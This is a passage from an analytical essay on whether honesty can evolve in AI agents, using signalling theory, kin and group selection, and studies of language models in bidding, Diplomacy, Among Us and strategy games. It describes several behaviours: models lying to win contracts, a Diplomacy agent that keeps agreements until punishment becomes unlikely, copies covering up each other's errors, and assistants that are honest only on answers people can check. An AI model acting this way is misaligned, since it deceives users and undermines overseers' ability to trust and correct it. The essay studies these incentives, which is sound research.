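| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | At least 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | At least 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 | None needed |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.05 | None needed |

The cost also has an upper limit, because sending the signal must be worthwhile for a thirsty beneficiary. At $r=0.5$ this limit is 0.9. Maynard Smith had expected the model to confirm that honest signals must be costly, and it did for part of the range. The cost-free signals at high relatedness were obvious in hindsight, but by his own account he had not thought of them until he did the algebra.

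The results so far support the view that honesty follows relatedness, with a middle range in which relatives need some extra reason not to lie. However, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, found that a stable honest signal isn't always better than silence. Suppose $r=0.5$ and the beneficiary is thirsty 90% of the time. Without signals, the donor does best by always giving. Both players then have higher inclusive fitness than when the beneficiary signals honestly at the lowest workable cost (1.40 against 1.35 for the beneficiary, and 1.30 against 1.29 for the donor). In a version where both players' need varies continuously, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both do better without signals whenever $r$ is below about 0.82, which includes siblings.

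Bergstrom and Lachmann were more optimistic a year later. Their 1998 paper, *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that honest free signals are also possible in this game under very general conditions, and that everyone does better with them. This is consistent with the table, which has only two states of need. When need comes in many degrees, senders across a broad range of need can use the same signal, and relatives who would lie about their exact need may still be honest about which range it falls in.

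It is harder to say whether honesty would evolve from a dishonest or silent start. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, simulated evolution in the game and found that even clones often end up with no communication, especially when the beneficiary is nearly always or hardly ever needy. In those cases the donor can do well by ignoring signals, and ignored signals have no effect for selection to act on. With some conflict of interest, honest signalling evolved from fewer than 20% of random starting populations in some cases.

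A mixture of honesty and lying is more likely between imperfect relatives. Suppose again that $r=0.5$, but that beneficiaries are thirsty only 20% of the time and signaling reduces the sender's payoff by 0.02, too little to keep everyone honest. Thirsty beneficiaries always signal. The population can settle where those that aren't thirsty signal 60% of the time and donors respond to 40% of signals. A beneficiary that signals then has only a 29% chance of being thirsty, compared with 20% for beneficiaries overall. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game with 1,000 starting populations each. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting populations reached full honesty. When agents could choose between a signal that reduced their payoff a little and one that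 reduced it a lot, partial honesty was far more common than either full honesty or silence.

### The game with learning agents

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learning agents play the game. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation and comes to prefer the best one. Their reward was inclusive fitness, so $r$ was just a number in the reward function. Beneficiaries could stay silent, send a weak signal with a penalty of 0.25, or send a strong one with a penalty of 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50, and the researchers ran every setting 1,000 times.

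| $r$ | $U$ | $V$ | Runs in which the beneficiary learned never to signal | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

In two of the three settings, the most common result was that the donor gave and the beneficiary never asked. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare this to animals that help each other unprompted, and conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

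That conclusion is too broad. It rests on games in which the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, a restriction justified on the grounds that the probability of thirst doesn't affect the result. But a donor whose partner is always in the same state learns nothing from a signal. Since sending one also lowers an agent's payoff, agents in such a game ought to stop signalling.

Mixing thirsty and non-thirsty rounds would not have helped with these numbers. In the last setting, giving brings the donor 1.85 whether or not its partner is thirsty, while keeping brings 1 if the partner is thirsty and 1.675 if it is not, so the donor should give either way. In the first setting it should keep either way. With $U=0.8$, $V=0.85$ and $r=0.5$, the donor should give only to a thirsty partner, and both signal costs in the study would be high enough to keep the signal honest.

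Their general argument against signalling has a related gap. They compare the beneficiary's payoffs with and without a signal while holding the donor's action fixed, so the signal is bound to look wasteful. The learning rule may also have prevented the donor from responding to the signal. They describe the donor as acting after it sees the signal, but each agent bases its choice on both players' actions in the previous round.

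The study shows that agents with a large stake in each other's success can learn to cooperate without telling each other anything. A fairer test of honesty would use a beneficiary that is thirsty about a quarter of the time and knows when it is, and a donor that can respond to the current signal. At a relatedness of $r=0.5$, an uninformed donor would then keep the water, so both sides could gain from an honest signal.

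### What relatedness means for AI models

Biologists usually estimate relatedness from a family tree. Fine-tuned models have ancestors too, but their ancestry is a poor guide to whether they share a particular trait, because a little fine-tuning can change how a model treats the truth while leaving most of its weights almost as they were. Relatedness for honesty concerns only the trait under selection. A formula that Nowak and colleagues give makes this easier to see:

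$$R=\frac{Q-\bar Q}{1-\bar Q}.$$

For honesty, $Q$ can be the chance that two interacting agents are the same type, both honest or both liars, and $\bar Q$ the same chance for two agents drawn from the whole population. In the two-group example, $Q$ is 0.68 and $\bar Q$ is 0.5, so relatedness is again 0.36.

Copies with identical weights have an $R$ of 1 if each team consists of copies of one model and different teams use different models. If every agent in the population is a copy of the same model, both $Q$ and $\bar Q$ are 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. This undefined result is somewhat fitting, since there are no different models to select between. Calling copies "perfect relatives" therefore makes sense only when they compete with other models.

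Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model into equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents. If the agents meet at random, $R$ is zero however similar their weights are, just as human strangers share nearly all of their DNA and still count as unrelated. If the developer always pairs an honest agent with a deceptive one, $R$ is −1, and selection works against honesty that helps the partner even when it doesn't reduce the honest agent's own reward.

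Models from different developers could have a higher relatedness than those variants. If agents choose partners by track record, 80% of an honest agent's partners might be honest, compared with 20% of a liar's. $R$ would then be 0.6, which is enough to favour truth in the food game even if the agents share no weights. $R$ would fall as soon as liars learned to fake a good record.

Experiments on relatedness between neural networks are scarce. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues let up to 2,500 small networks move around a grid, eat plants and reproduce. Each offspring received its parent's weights with a little random noise, so the researchers treated relatedness between parent and child as close to 1. The networks did not learn during their lives, and nothing rewarded them for feeding their young. The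 researchers then made life harder for infants, for instance by reducing the energy they got from each plant.

Agents fed others more, and directed more of that feeding at their own offspring, when being fed lengthened an infant's life more, as Hamilton's rule would predict. The size of this benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much agents fed others. Both effects weakened when agents could not recognise their offspring, and weakened further when offspring were born at random places on the grid. Placing offspring at random resembles drawing new random partners for every training episode.

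These agents passed energy rather than information, unlike the robots that other researchers have bred at five levels of relatedness. Relatedness between networks still depends on who meets whom, which a developer controls. The agents were also selective, which matters for anyone hoping for general honesty. They could tell their own young from others', and they favoured their own more strongly in runs where they fed others more.

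### Whether a shared update makes copies behave like clones

Since copies in self-play usually share their weights, it would be natural to assume that they behave like clones, with $r=1$. The mathematics doesn't bear this out. With the policy-gradient method, the update has the form

$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_i\Big(R_i+g\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $a_i$ is the action copy $i$ took, and $R_i$ is the reward it received. The last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes that action more likely, and the bracket sets how strongly to change them. As before, $g$ is the weight on the other copies' rewards.

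Ordinary self-play corresponds to $g=0$, which is why it favoured lying in the food game. Although the copies share every weight, the incentive to lie is the same as between unrelated agents. At $g=1$ the update follows the team's total, which favoured truth.

In evolution, a gene's effects on its other carriers help determine whether it spreads, because a gene that harms them leaves fewer copies. In gradient training, agents can share a trait without its effects on the others counting in what each one learns. A developer can have identical agents that learn to exploit each other, or unrelated agents that are rewarded for each other's success as much as for their own. The weight on other agents' rewards therefore corresponds to relatedness. If training instead compares whole networks by their average reward over both roles, a trait's effects on other agents that share it count again, as they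 do in evolution.

Setting $g=1$ does not help in zero-sum games such as those in SPIRAL, because the total is always zero and the model would have nothing to learn from.

### Where humans fall

People who talk to a model are not part of the population that training selects from and leave no copies in it, so in Hamilton's terms their relatedness to the model is zero. However much a model's honesty helps them, it does not make honest models more common through $r$. Honesty towards people can still spread if it benefits the model itself, for instance because developers discard models they catch lying, but that works by changing $c$. In the Sidney game, a beneficiary with no stake in the donor's survival gains the full 0.15 from a lie, more than at any level of relatedness in the table.

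In reinforcement learning, $g$ is only a number in the reward function, so a developer can give a model a stake in a person's success even if the model doesn't resemble the person. But that success is hard to measure. In a game, each agent has an exact score, while a developer usually has only a person's rating of an answer, which a pleasing lie can raise.

High relatedness among AI agents could also make them less honest with people. Suppose a human asks one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If the checker reports a mistake, it earns 1 point and the other copy loses 3. By keeping quiet, the checker gives up 1 point to save the other copy 3, so by Hamilton's rule, selection favours the cover-up when their relatedness $r$ exceeds 1/3.

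## The view that agents will deceive unless lying costs them

A penalty could stop that cover-up even between clones. In Hamilton's accounting, the checker gains $3r-1$ by keeping quiet, which is at most 2 points, so an average penalty of more than 2 points for silence would make reporting the mistake the better choice. People who think individual incentives determine whether agents deceive expect an agent to send whichever signal earns it the most, whoever is listening. When researchers selected robots by their individual scores, the robots did evolve to conceal food from each other. On this view, AI agents will be honest with humans, as with each other, to the extent that people can penalize lies.

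### What free messages can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Much of what AI agents write to each other fits that description. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender that knows something a receiver needs to know, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports no more than a range that contains the truth.

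Suppose one AI agent hands out computing time and another asks for it. A job needs anything from 0 to 100 hours, all equally likely, and only the asking agent knows how many. The allocating agent wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the asking agent wants 5 hours more. Each agent's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the hours granted and the hours it wants. If the allocating agent believed exact figures, the asking agent would add 5 to each. The allocating agent would learn to subtract 5, the asking agent would then add 10, and so on, so no exact figure would stay believable. The asking agent can still be believed if it reports only which of three suitably chosen ranges the job falls in.

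| Report | Hours granted |
|---|---|
| "Less than about 13 hours" | 7 |
| "Between 13 and 47 hours" | 30 |
| "More than 47 hours" | 73 |

An agent whose job needs 13⅓ hours would like 18⅓, which is halfway between the two smaller grants (6⅔ and 30 before rounding). If its job needs less, the smaller grant is closer to what it wants, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 20 hours, or four times the disagreement. As the disagreement grows, fewer ranges fit, and once it reaches 25 hours the reports convey nothing. Even when interests are close, the agents can get stuck with useless messages, as simulated clones often did in the Sidney game.

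All three reports are true. The conflict makes the asking agent vague, but it can't gain by lying because the allocating agent knows its bias and allows for it. A lie can succeed only if the receiver has not worked this out. The asking agent is also worse off because it isn't believable. The grants miss what it wants by 13.6 hours (a root-mean-square average), instead of the 5 they would miss by if it could bind itself to report exact figures. Being bound to the truth would help it over many jobs, even though on any single job it would gain more by adding a few hours to the true figure.

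### Ways to make lying expensive

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the seller with the best goods will do so. The seller with the next best will then do the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers have reason to be suspicious of silence. This argument doesn't apply to claims about what an agent intends to do next, because nobody can verify them at the time.

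Another solution is a signal that is harder to send when it is false. For example, an agent can show that it is good at a type of problem by solving a difficult one while the client watches. An incompetent agent can't do this, so nobody needs to catch it lying.

Receivers can also test every claim. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) studies a game by Enquist in which two animals want the same resource. Each is strong or weak, only it knows which, and it can make either of two free displays. Strong animals attack any rival that displays strength, so they don't have to know whether it is bluffing. A weak animal that bluffs scares off other weak animals but is beaten whenever it meets a strong one. Suppose half the animals are strong, the resource is worth 10, and two weak animals that fight each lose 2. Bluffing then does worse than honesty if a bluffer loses more than 7 in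 a beating. If only one animal in five is strong, the loss has to be more than 28, because bluffers meet strong opponents less often.

The penalty needed to deter lying depends on how often lies are detected. A successful lie in the food game earns the sender 2 extra points, so if a monitor catches a share $q$ of lies and fines the sender $F$ points for each, honesty requires $qF>2$. If the monitor catches one lie in ten, the fine must exceed 20 points. If it also fines a share $f$ of truthful messages, the condition becomes $(q-f)F>2$. When the monitor can't tell lies from truths, $f=q$ and no fine is large enough to deter lying.

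Repeated dealings can replace the fine. Suppose that the same two agents play the food game again with probability $\delta$ after each round, and that a sender the receiver has stopped believing gets 2 points a round. Lying gains 2 points now and, if the receiver notices, loses 2 points in every later round. Honesty is the better choice when

$$2<q\cdot\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta>\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

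For honesty to be the sender's better strategy, the chance of another round has to be above 50% if the receiver notices every lie, and above 80% if it notices a quarter of them. If the receiver notices none, lying is better however likely another round is. An AI agent that a developer shuts down after one job has no later rounds to lose, unless its training also counts rewards from later jobs.

Reputation extends this to strangers, who can learn how an agent treated others. But the reports that make up a reputation can also be lies, since an agent may gain by slandering a rival or covering for a copy of itself. Reputation also works only if agents act on bad reports, and in some teams of language models they copy the cheating instead.

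| What keeps the sender honest | Who has to detect lies |
|---|---|
| A signal that is harder to send when false | Nobody |
| Opponents that test every claim | Nobody |
| A fine for lying | Whoever imposes it |
| Repeated dealings with one partner | That partner |
| Reputation | Somebody who then reports them truthfully |

### Bidding for work without inspections

In *Evolving Deception* (March 2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues tested language models in a setting with none of these safeguards. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two models bid for a contract and a third model, GPT-4o, acted as the client. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a web shop within 14 days for at most \$5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who charges at least \$6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, so each bidder has an obvious reason to lie about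 its weak point. A separate auditing model compared the bidders' statements with the facts.

The researchers ran each of six models with instructions that allowed deception and with instructions that didn't mention it. The bidder then reviewed a session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions.

| Model | Sessions with a lie before adapting, deception not mentioned | Wins before and after, deception allowed | Wins before and after, deception not mentioned |
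|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 12% → 56% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 4% → 24% | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 0% → 30% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 8% → 46% | 6% → 48% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 10% → 42% | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 6% → 46% | 4% → 36% |

Nearly every session contained a lie before any adaptation, so that share had little room to rise, but lies became more frequent within sessions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the share of GPT-5's turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Most of these falsehoods were probably deliberate. In a smaller set of runs with no guidance on honesty, Gemini's written reflections showed a decision to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's did in 60%.

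The rise in win rates is less impressive than it looks. The "before" figures come from contests in which each bidder submitted a single proposal, and the opposing bidders won at most 8% of those, so the client must have turned nearly everybody down. When the researchers let the bidders debate over several rounds, with no rewriting of instructions, one of them always won. The self-revision procedure uses five-round sessions, and if the "after" figures come from those, the change of format could account for much of the gain. Only one of the twelve adapted win rates is above the 50% that two equally persuasive bidders would each get.

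Ying and colleagues also compared three conditions, using three models and ten scenarios. Agents revised their instructions without guidance, with advice to win by deceiving, or with advice to stay truthful because getting caught would ruin their reputation. The game had no way to catch them lying. With the advice to stay truthful, Gemini won every contest, but Gemini and Kimi still made false statements in roughly 40% of their turns. They also made 5.3 to 5.4 separate false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

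The evidence that deception transfers better comes from testing strategies that agents had developed in one scenario in nine new ones. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of these. With deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while Qwen with truthful guidance won 67%, or about six out of nine. It makes sense that lying would transfer well here, because the client was instructed to consider whether a bidder had promised to meet the requirements, and an agent can promise that for any contract. A truthful bidder has to find an actual ability that suits the new client. The comparison is small, though, and it is between agents that lied a lot and agents that lied somewhat less often.

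### Whether lying is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy has this property if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Write $E(X,Y)$ for what an agent using $X$ earns in a population that uses $Y$. Deception $D$ is stable against honesty $H$ if

$$E(D,D)>E(H,D),$$

or if those two are equal and $E(D,H)>E(H,H)$. The bidding study measured neither side of this comparison. One agent rewrote a text prompt once. No weights changed, there was no population for a rare honest bidder to enter, and the client had no chance to learn that bidders lie. The study does show that lying can be a good reply to a client who believes what it reads.

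In Számadó's simulations, each animal carried genes for its strength, its display and its response to each display, which allowed 36 strategies. Számadó ran ten simulations for each of about 3,000 combinations of payoffs from one earlier model, and let mutation introduce any strategy. Some populations became honest, and others settled into a lasting mixture of honest animals and bluffers. Most populations that started from random behaviour ended up with no meaningful signals, but honest signalling was among the most common outcomes when they started from eight strategies that included honest ones. The habits that language models start with may likewise matter as much as their incentives.

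Lying may also fail to win once receivers expect it. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without getting voted out. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, now a fairly weak model. They deceived mostly through vague or hedged talk and rarely stated outright falsehoods. They deceived more under social pressure, but deception was not reliably linked to winning. Unlike the client in the bidding study, everyone in this game knows that someone is hiding something, and vagueness is roughly what Sobel and Crawford's model would predict for such an audience.

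### Threats and promises among neighbours

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 copies of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini into a game where each agent built industry and an army, and could attack one neighbour per turn to seize its industry. All the agents used up a common biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore it. Before each turn, agents could tell their neighbours whom they would attack next, if anyone.

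In runs where the prompt gave no permission to lie, 44% of declarations did not match the agent's next move. With permission, the figure was 65%. These numbers measure signal reliability better than honesty, because an agent may sincerely announce an attack and then call it off when it sees its neighbour's new army. But permission to lie didn't change the rules of the game, so changed plans can't easily explain the increase. Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% of declarations to 34%. Promising peace and then attacking never made up more than about 2% of declarations.

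Some runs also gave agents a summary of how often each neighbour's earlier declarations had proved true. With this memory, agents broke fewer promises of peace, but the total share of false declarations stayed about the same. This is only limited evidence against reputation as a remedy. A bad record deters an agent only if others treat the agent worse because of it and the agent changes its behaviour in response. The game involved no training, so agents could respond only by reasoning about their reputations within a single run. Memory did seem to help agents cope with unreliable declarations. Without permission to lie, they preserved 54% of the biosphere with memory and 40% without it. With permission, they preserved 61% and 46%.

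### Diplomacy agents that punish broken agreements

The strongest reply to the pessimists is an older experiment in which liars did face consequences and could adapt to them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let agents that had learned Diplomacy through imitation and reinforcement learning agree on contracts about their next moves. One set of rules let two players agree not to attack each other, and another let them agree on the exact moves each would make. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

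The researchers then made contracts non-binding. Some agents kept their agreements, while others simulated the next turn and broke an agreement whenever that looked better. The second group won two to three times as often as the first.

One defence was to stop negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement. A stronger one was to sanction it. After a breach by player $j$, a sanctioning agent $i$ chose moves that maximised

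$$V_i-\alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the punishment gets. The experiments used $\alpha=1$. When most players were sanctioning agents, those that broke contracts at every opportunity won less often than the others.

Kramár and colleagues next built a more careful contract-breaker. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tuned both thresholds to win against six sanctioning agents. The tuned agent honoured 99.8% of its contracts under the peace rules and 99.7% under the exact-move rules. It still won more often than the sanctioning agents, by 1.7% and 1.0% respectively.

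The agent broke few agreements, and it broke them late. Under the peace rules, its first breach came at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. Players that judged it by its record would have trusted it completely until that first breach. It kept its promises only while others could punish it for breaking them. This would be dangerous in an AI system that was becoming more capable than the people overseeing it, because its record would look best just before it stopped predicting what the system would do.

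The game also made punishment unusually easy, because every breach became visible as soon as the players moved, so $q$ was 1. Even so, punishing a contract-breaker reduces the punisher's chance of winning, while the other players benefit from the deterrent. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, because its members can gain by giving up punishment or by breaking agreements themselves. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system may be needed to stop cooperation from eroding.

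### Whether people choose honest partners or convincing ones

People could supply the incentive themselves by choosing honest AI systems over dishonest ones. Jiang, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested how well people choose in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a person could keep 10 points or invest them with one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the person could ask both candidates a question. Some candidates were human and others were GPT-4o bots, which had no instructions about strategy and did not learn during the game.

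In the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average, compared with 11 for humans, and kept their promises more reliably. Even without being told which candidates were bots, people had a good clue, because bots' messages were more than twice as long. Choosing whoever wrote more would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that had one. Yet people chose bots 41% of the time and humans 45%, and kept their points in the remaining rounds. They seemed to attribute the bots' generosity to humans. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* that by the last round people expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned only 9.7.

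Labels changed this in the second experiment. People who could see which candidates were bots avoided them at first, choosing bots 36% of the time and humans 53% in the first two rounds. By the second half of the game they preferred bots, choosing them 54% of the time and humans 39%. They also learned to believe the bots' promises and discount the humans'. In a longer third experiment, people came to favour bots even without labels, but more of them also stopped investing.

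This is encouraging for the idea that human choice can reward honesty, although the experiment didn't select anything, because the bots stayed the same whether people chose them or not. The experiment also made honesty easy to recognise, because after every round the screen showed how much both candidates had decided to return, chosen or not. People who ask an AI model to summarise a long contract or explain a medical result rarely get feedback like that.

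Without feedback, people may choose more like the client model did in the bidding contests. To check the model's decisions, Ying and colleagues had two human experts read 50 of the contests and pick the winners. The experts agreed with the model 96% of the time, in contests where nearly all the bidders had lied.

It also matters whether a reputation belongs to an individual agent or is shared by a group. The labels in Jiang and colleagues' experiments identified candidates as bots but didn't distinguish one bot from another, so a bot that kept more for itself would still have benefited from the others' good reputation. AI agents sold under one brand can share a reputation in the same way. Losing customers after a scandal gives the developer a reason to want honest models, but it doesn't change an individual agent's reward during training unless the developer accounts for it in the score.

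Suppose people can check 20 of every 100 answers they get. One assistant is always honest. Another is honest on those 20 and tells people what they want to hear on the other 80. Neither is caught lying, and the second is more pleasant to use, so people choose it. Selection then favours the ability to recognise which answers people can check. If the second assistant can't recognise them, people catch a fifth of its lies. If a lie gains it $g$ and getting caught loses it $L$, lying is worthwhile only if $g>0.2L$. Unpredictable checks can therefore reward honesty even on answers that nobody checks. But the checks have to stay unpredictable to an agent that is learning, and the tuned Diplomacy agent used only two numbers to find when it could safely break an agreement.

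## The view that honesty will stop at the edge of the group

One hope is that agents that learn to be honest with each other will, out of habit, also be honest with people when giving answers that people cannot check. The fourth view is that selection will gradually remove this habit. A group gains when its members are honest with each other but gains little or nothing from their honesty with outsiders, so agents that are honest only within the group will do better than agents that are honest with everyone.

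### One disposition or two

In the earlier example with two groups of ten agents, one 80% honest and the other 20%, the honest share of the population rose from 50% to 56.7% in one generation. Suppose the agents also deal with humans, and that honesty towards humans lowers an agent's fitness by 0.5 and does not benefit its group. If a single disposition governs honesty towards everyone, each honest agent loses 1.5 units of fitness instead of 1.

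| | Mostly honest group | Mostly lying group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per honest agent | 3.5 | 0.5 | |
| Copies per liar | 5 | 2 | |
| Honest agents afterwards | 28 of 38 | 1 of 17 | 29 of 55 |
| Honest share | 80% to 73.7% | 20% to 5.9% | 50% to 52.7% |

Honesty still spreads, though more slowly, and humans benefit from it even though nobody selected for honesty towards them.

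Now suppose that honesty towards humans is a separate trait. Half the agents in each group have it, and they are no more likely than the rest to be honest with their groupmates. Competition between the groups doesn't affect this trait, because it is equally common in both, so the trait only lowers the fitness of the agents that have it. Honesty towards humans falls from 50% to 45.5%, while honesty among the agents rises to 57.3%.

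Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the two kinds of honesty and $k$ for the fitness an agent loses by being honest with humans. If half the agents have each trait, and the correlation holds between groups as well as within them, honesty towards humans spreads when

$$\rho\,(rb-c)>k.$$

The surplus from honesty among agents, $rb-c$, is 0.8 in this example, so with $k=0.5$ the correlation has to be above 0.625.

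Even a strong correlation may not last. Suppose a mutation in the mostly honest group produces an agent that is honest with its groupmates but lies to humans. It leaves 4 copies, while the agents that are honest with everyone leave 3.5. It also contributes as much to the group as they do, so competition between groups does not stop it from replacing them.

The argument therefore depends on whether an agent can tell humans from other agents, and act on the difference, without losing much fitness. The arrangement that most favours honesty is a team made up of copies of one agent. Such a team has a fitness of 4.5 if it is honest with everyone. A team that tries to lie only to humans gains 0.5 if it recognises every human, but it would lose 4 if it mistook all its own members for humans, because their messages to each other would become useless. Trying to lie only to humans increases fitness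 only if the team mistakes members for humans less than an eighth as often as it correctly recognises humans. Agents might make more mistakes than that if humans and agents wrote alike and used the same channel, but they would easily stay below the limit if the system labelled each message with its source.

Training that involves no humans cannot select for either honesty or lying towards them. The agents' behaviour when they first meet people then depends on how their habits generalise, and later training with people can still make their honesty with humans diverge from their honesty with each other.

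So far, a lie to a human has helped only the liar. Suppose instead that it helps the liar's whole group, as it might in a sales team rewarded for its joint revenue. All agents are honest within their groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other are honest with humans. A lie still adds 0.5 to the liar's fitness, but now every member's fitness also rises by 2 times the share of their group that lies to humans. Honesty towards humans falls from 50% to 44.7% in one generation, compared with 47.4% if lies help only the liar. Competition between the groups causes nearly three-quarters of the larger fall.

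### Loyalty and hostility that evolve together

In these examples the agents lie to humans because they benefit from it. Some evolutionary models go further and suggest that loyalty to a group can evolve together with hostility towards outsiders. The best known is in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007). It concerns generosity and fighting, not honesty, but it raises the same problem of a trait that helps the group and disadvantages the individuals who have it.

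Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of early human foragers, each with 26 members per generation. Each agent was either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which its whole group shared, so its own share was less than 0.001. Only tolerant agents gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Selection within a group therefore worked against both altruism and parochialism.

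Every generation, each group met another. The meeting was more likely to turn hostile when a larger number of agents in the two groups were parochial. Only agents that were both parochial and altruistic would fight, and a hostile meeting was more likely to become a war when these fighters made up a much larger share of one group than of the other. War killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the winners' share of fighters was 20 percentage points higher than the losers', half of the losing group's survivors also died, and the winners' offspring replaced the dead.

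The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents were altruistic and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were around 85%, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. Neither trait could have spread without the other, because altruism needed wars in which more altruistic groups replaced less altruistic ones, and hostility led to war only when some agents were willing to risk their lives for the group. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the figure that Choi and Bowles cite for real foragers, so the result did not require an implausible amount of killing.

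A developer would come close to this model by making teams of agents fight and replacing the losers with copies of the winners. But group selection doesn't require fighting. The developer can give every team the same task separately and compare their scores, so no team gains by harming another. Humans are also more like the model's peaceful trading partners, whose cooperation parochial agents give up, than like the losing group, because an AI team that deceives a customer doesn't replace the customer with copies of itself.

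Parochial altruists became less common when groups were larger or when more agents moved between them. But both changes also weaken group selection for honesty, which makes it harder to get loyalty without hostility.

Choi and Bowles stressed that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism, and that they had no evidence that genes for these traits exist. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic reading of the model implausible, after heavy criticism of the assumptions Choi and Bowles used to fit it to prehistory. Those objections don't apply to another reading, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. This reading is also more relevant to AI agents, because training can change them quickly.

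### A coloured tag is enough

Agents can also come to favour their own group without any fighting. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod placed simple agents on a 50-by-50 grid and gave each agent one of four coloured tags. The tag did not affect what an agent could do. Each agent had two rules, one for whether to help neighbours with its own tag and one for whether to help neighbours with a different tag. Helping lowered the helper's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raised the neighbour's by 0.03. Offspring appeared in an empty cell next to the parent and usually inherited its tag and both rules.

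| Strategy | Helps its own tag | Helps other tags | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Humanitarian agents often do well in this model at first. While the grid is mostly empty, an agent's neighbours tend to be its relatives, and humanitarian and ethnocentric agents treat relatives the same way as each other. After about 300 rounds the grid fills up and clusters with different tags meet. Along the borders, humanitarians help ethnocentric neighbours and get nothing back, so the ethnocentric agents win the cells that free up. In runs without ethnocentric agents, humanitarians end up as 84% of the population, so selfish agents are not what holds them back.

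*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) finds that more cooperation evolves in its model when the groups are removed, and argues from this that cooperation doesn't depend on favouring one's own group. It also finds that small changes in where agents reproduce greatly affect how often ethnocentrism appears. It traces ethnocentrism to settings where agents are very likely to interact with close relatives. A matching tag is a good sign of kinship in those settings because offspring inherit the tag and stay nearby.

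This brings the model close to the view that honesty depends on relatedness, and it suggests a risk in training an agent mostly with its own copies. If the agent occasionally meets others and can tell them from its copies, selection can favour a rule that applies only to copies. However, ethnocentric agents lose part of their advantage when the outsider is a human. An agent that doesn't help a human still saves 0.01, but it gains nothing from denying the human 0.03, because the human does not compete with it for a cell.

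### Indifference is enough for lying

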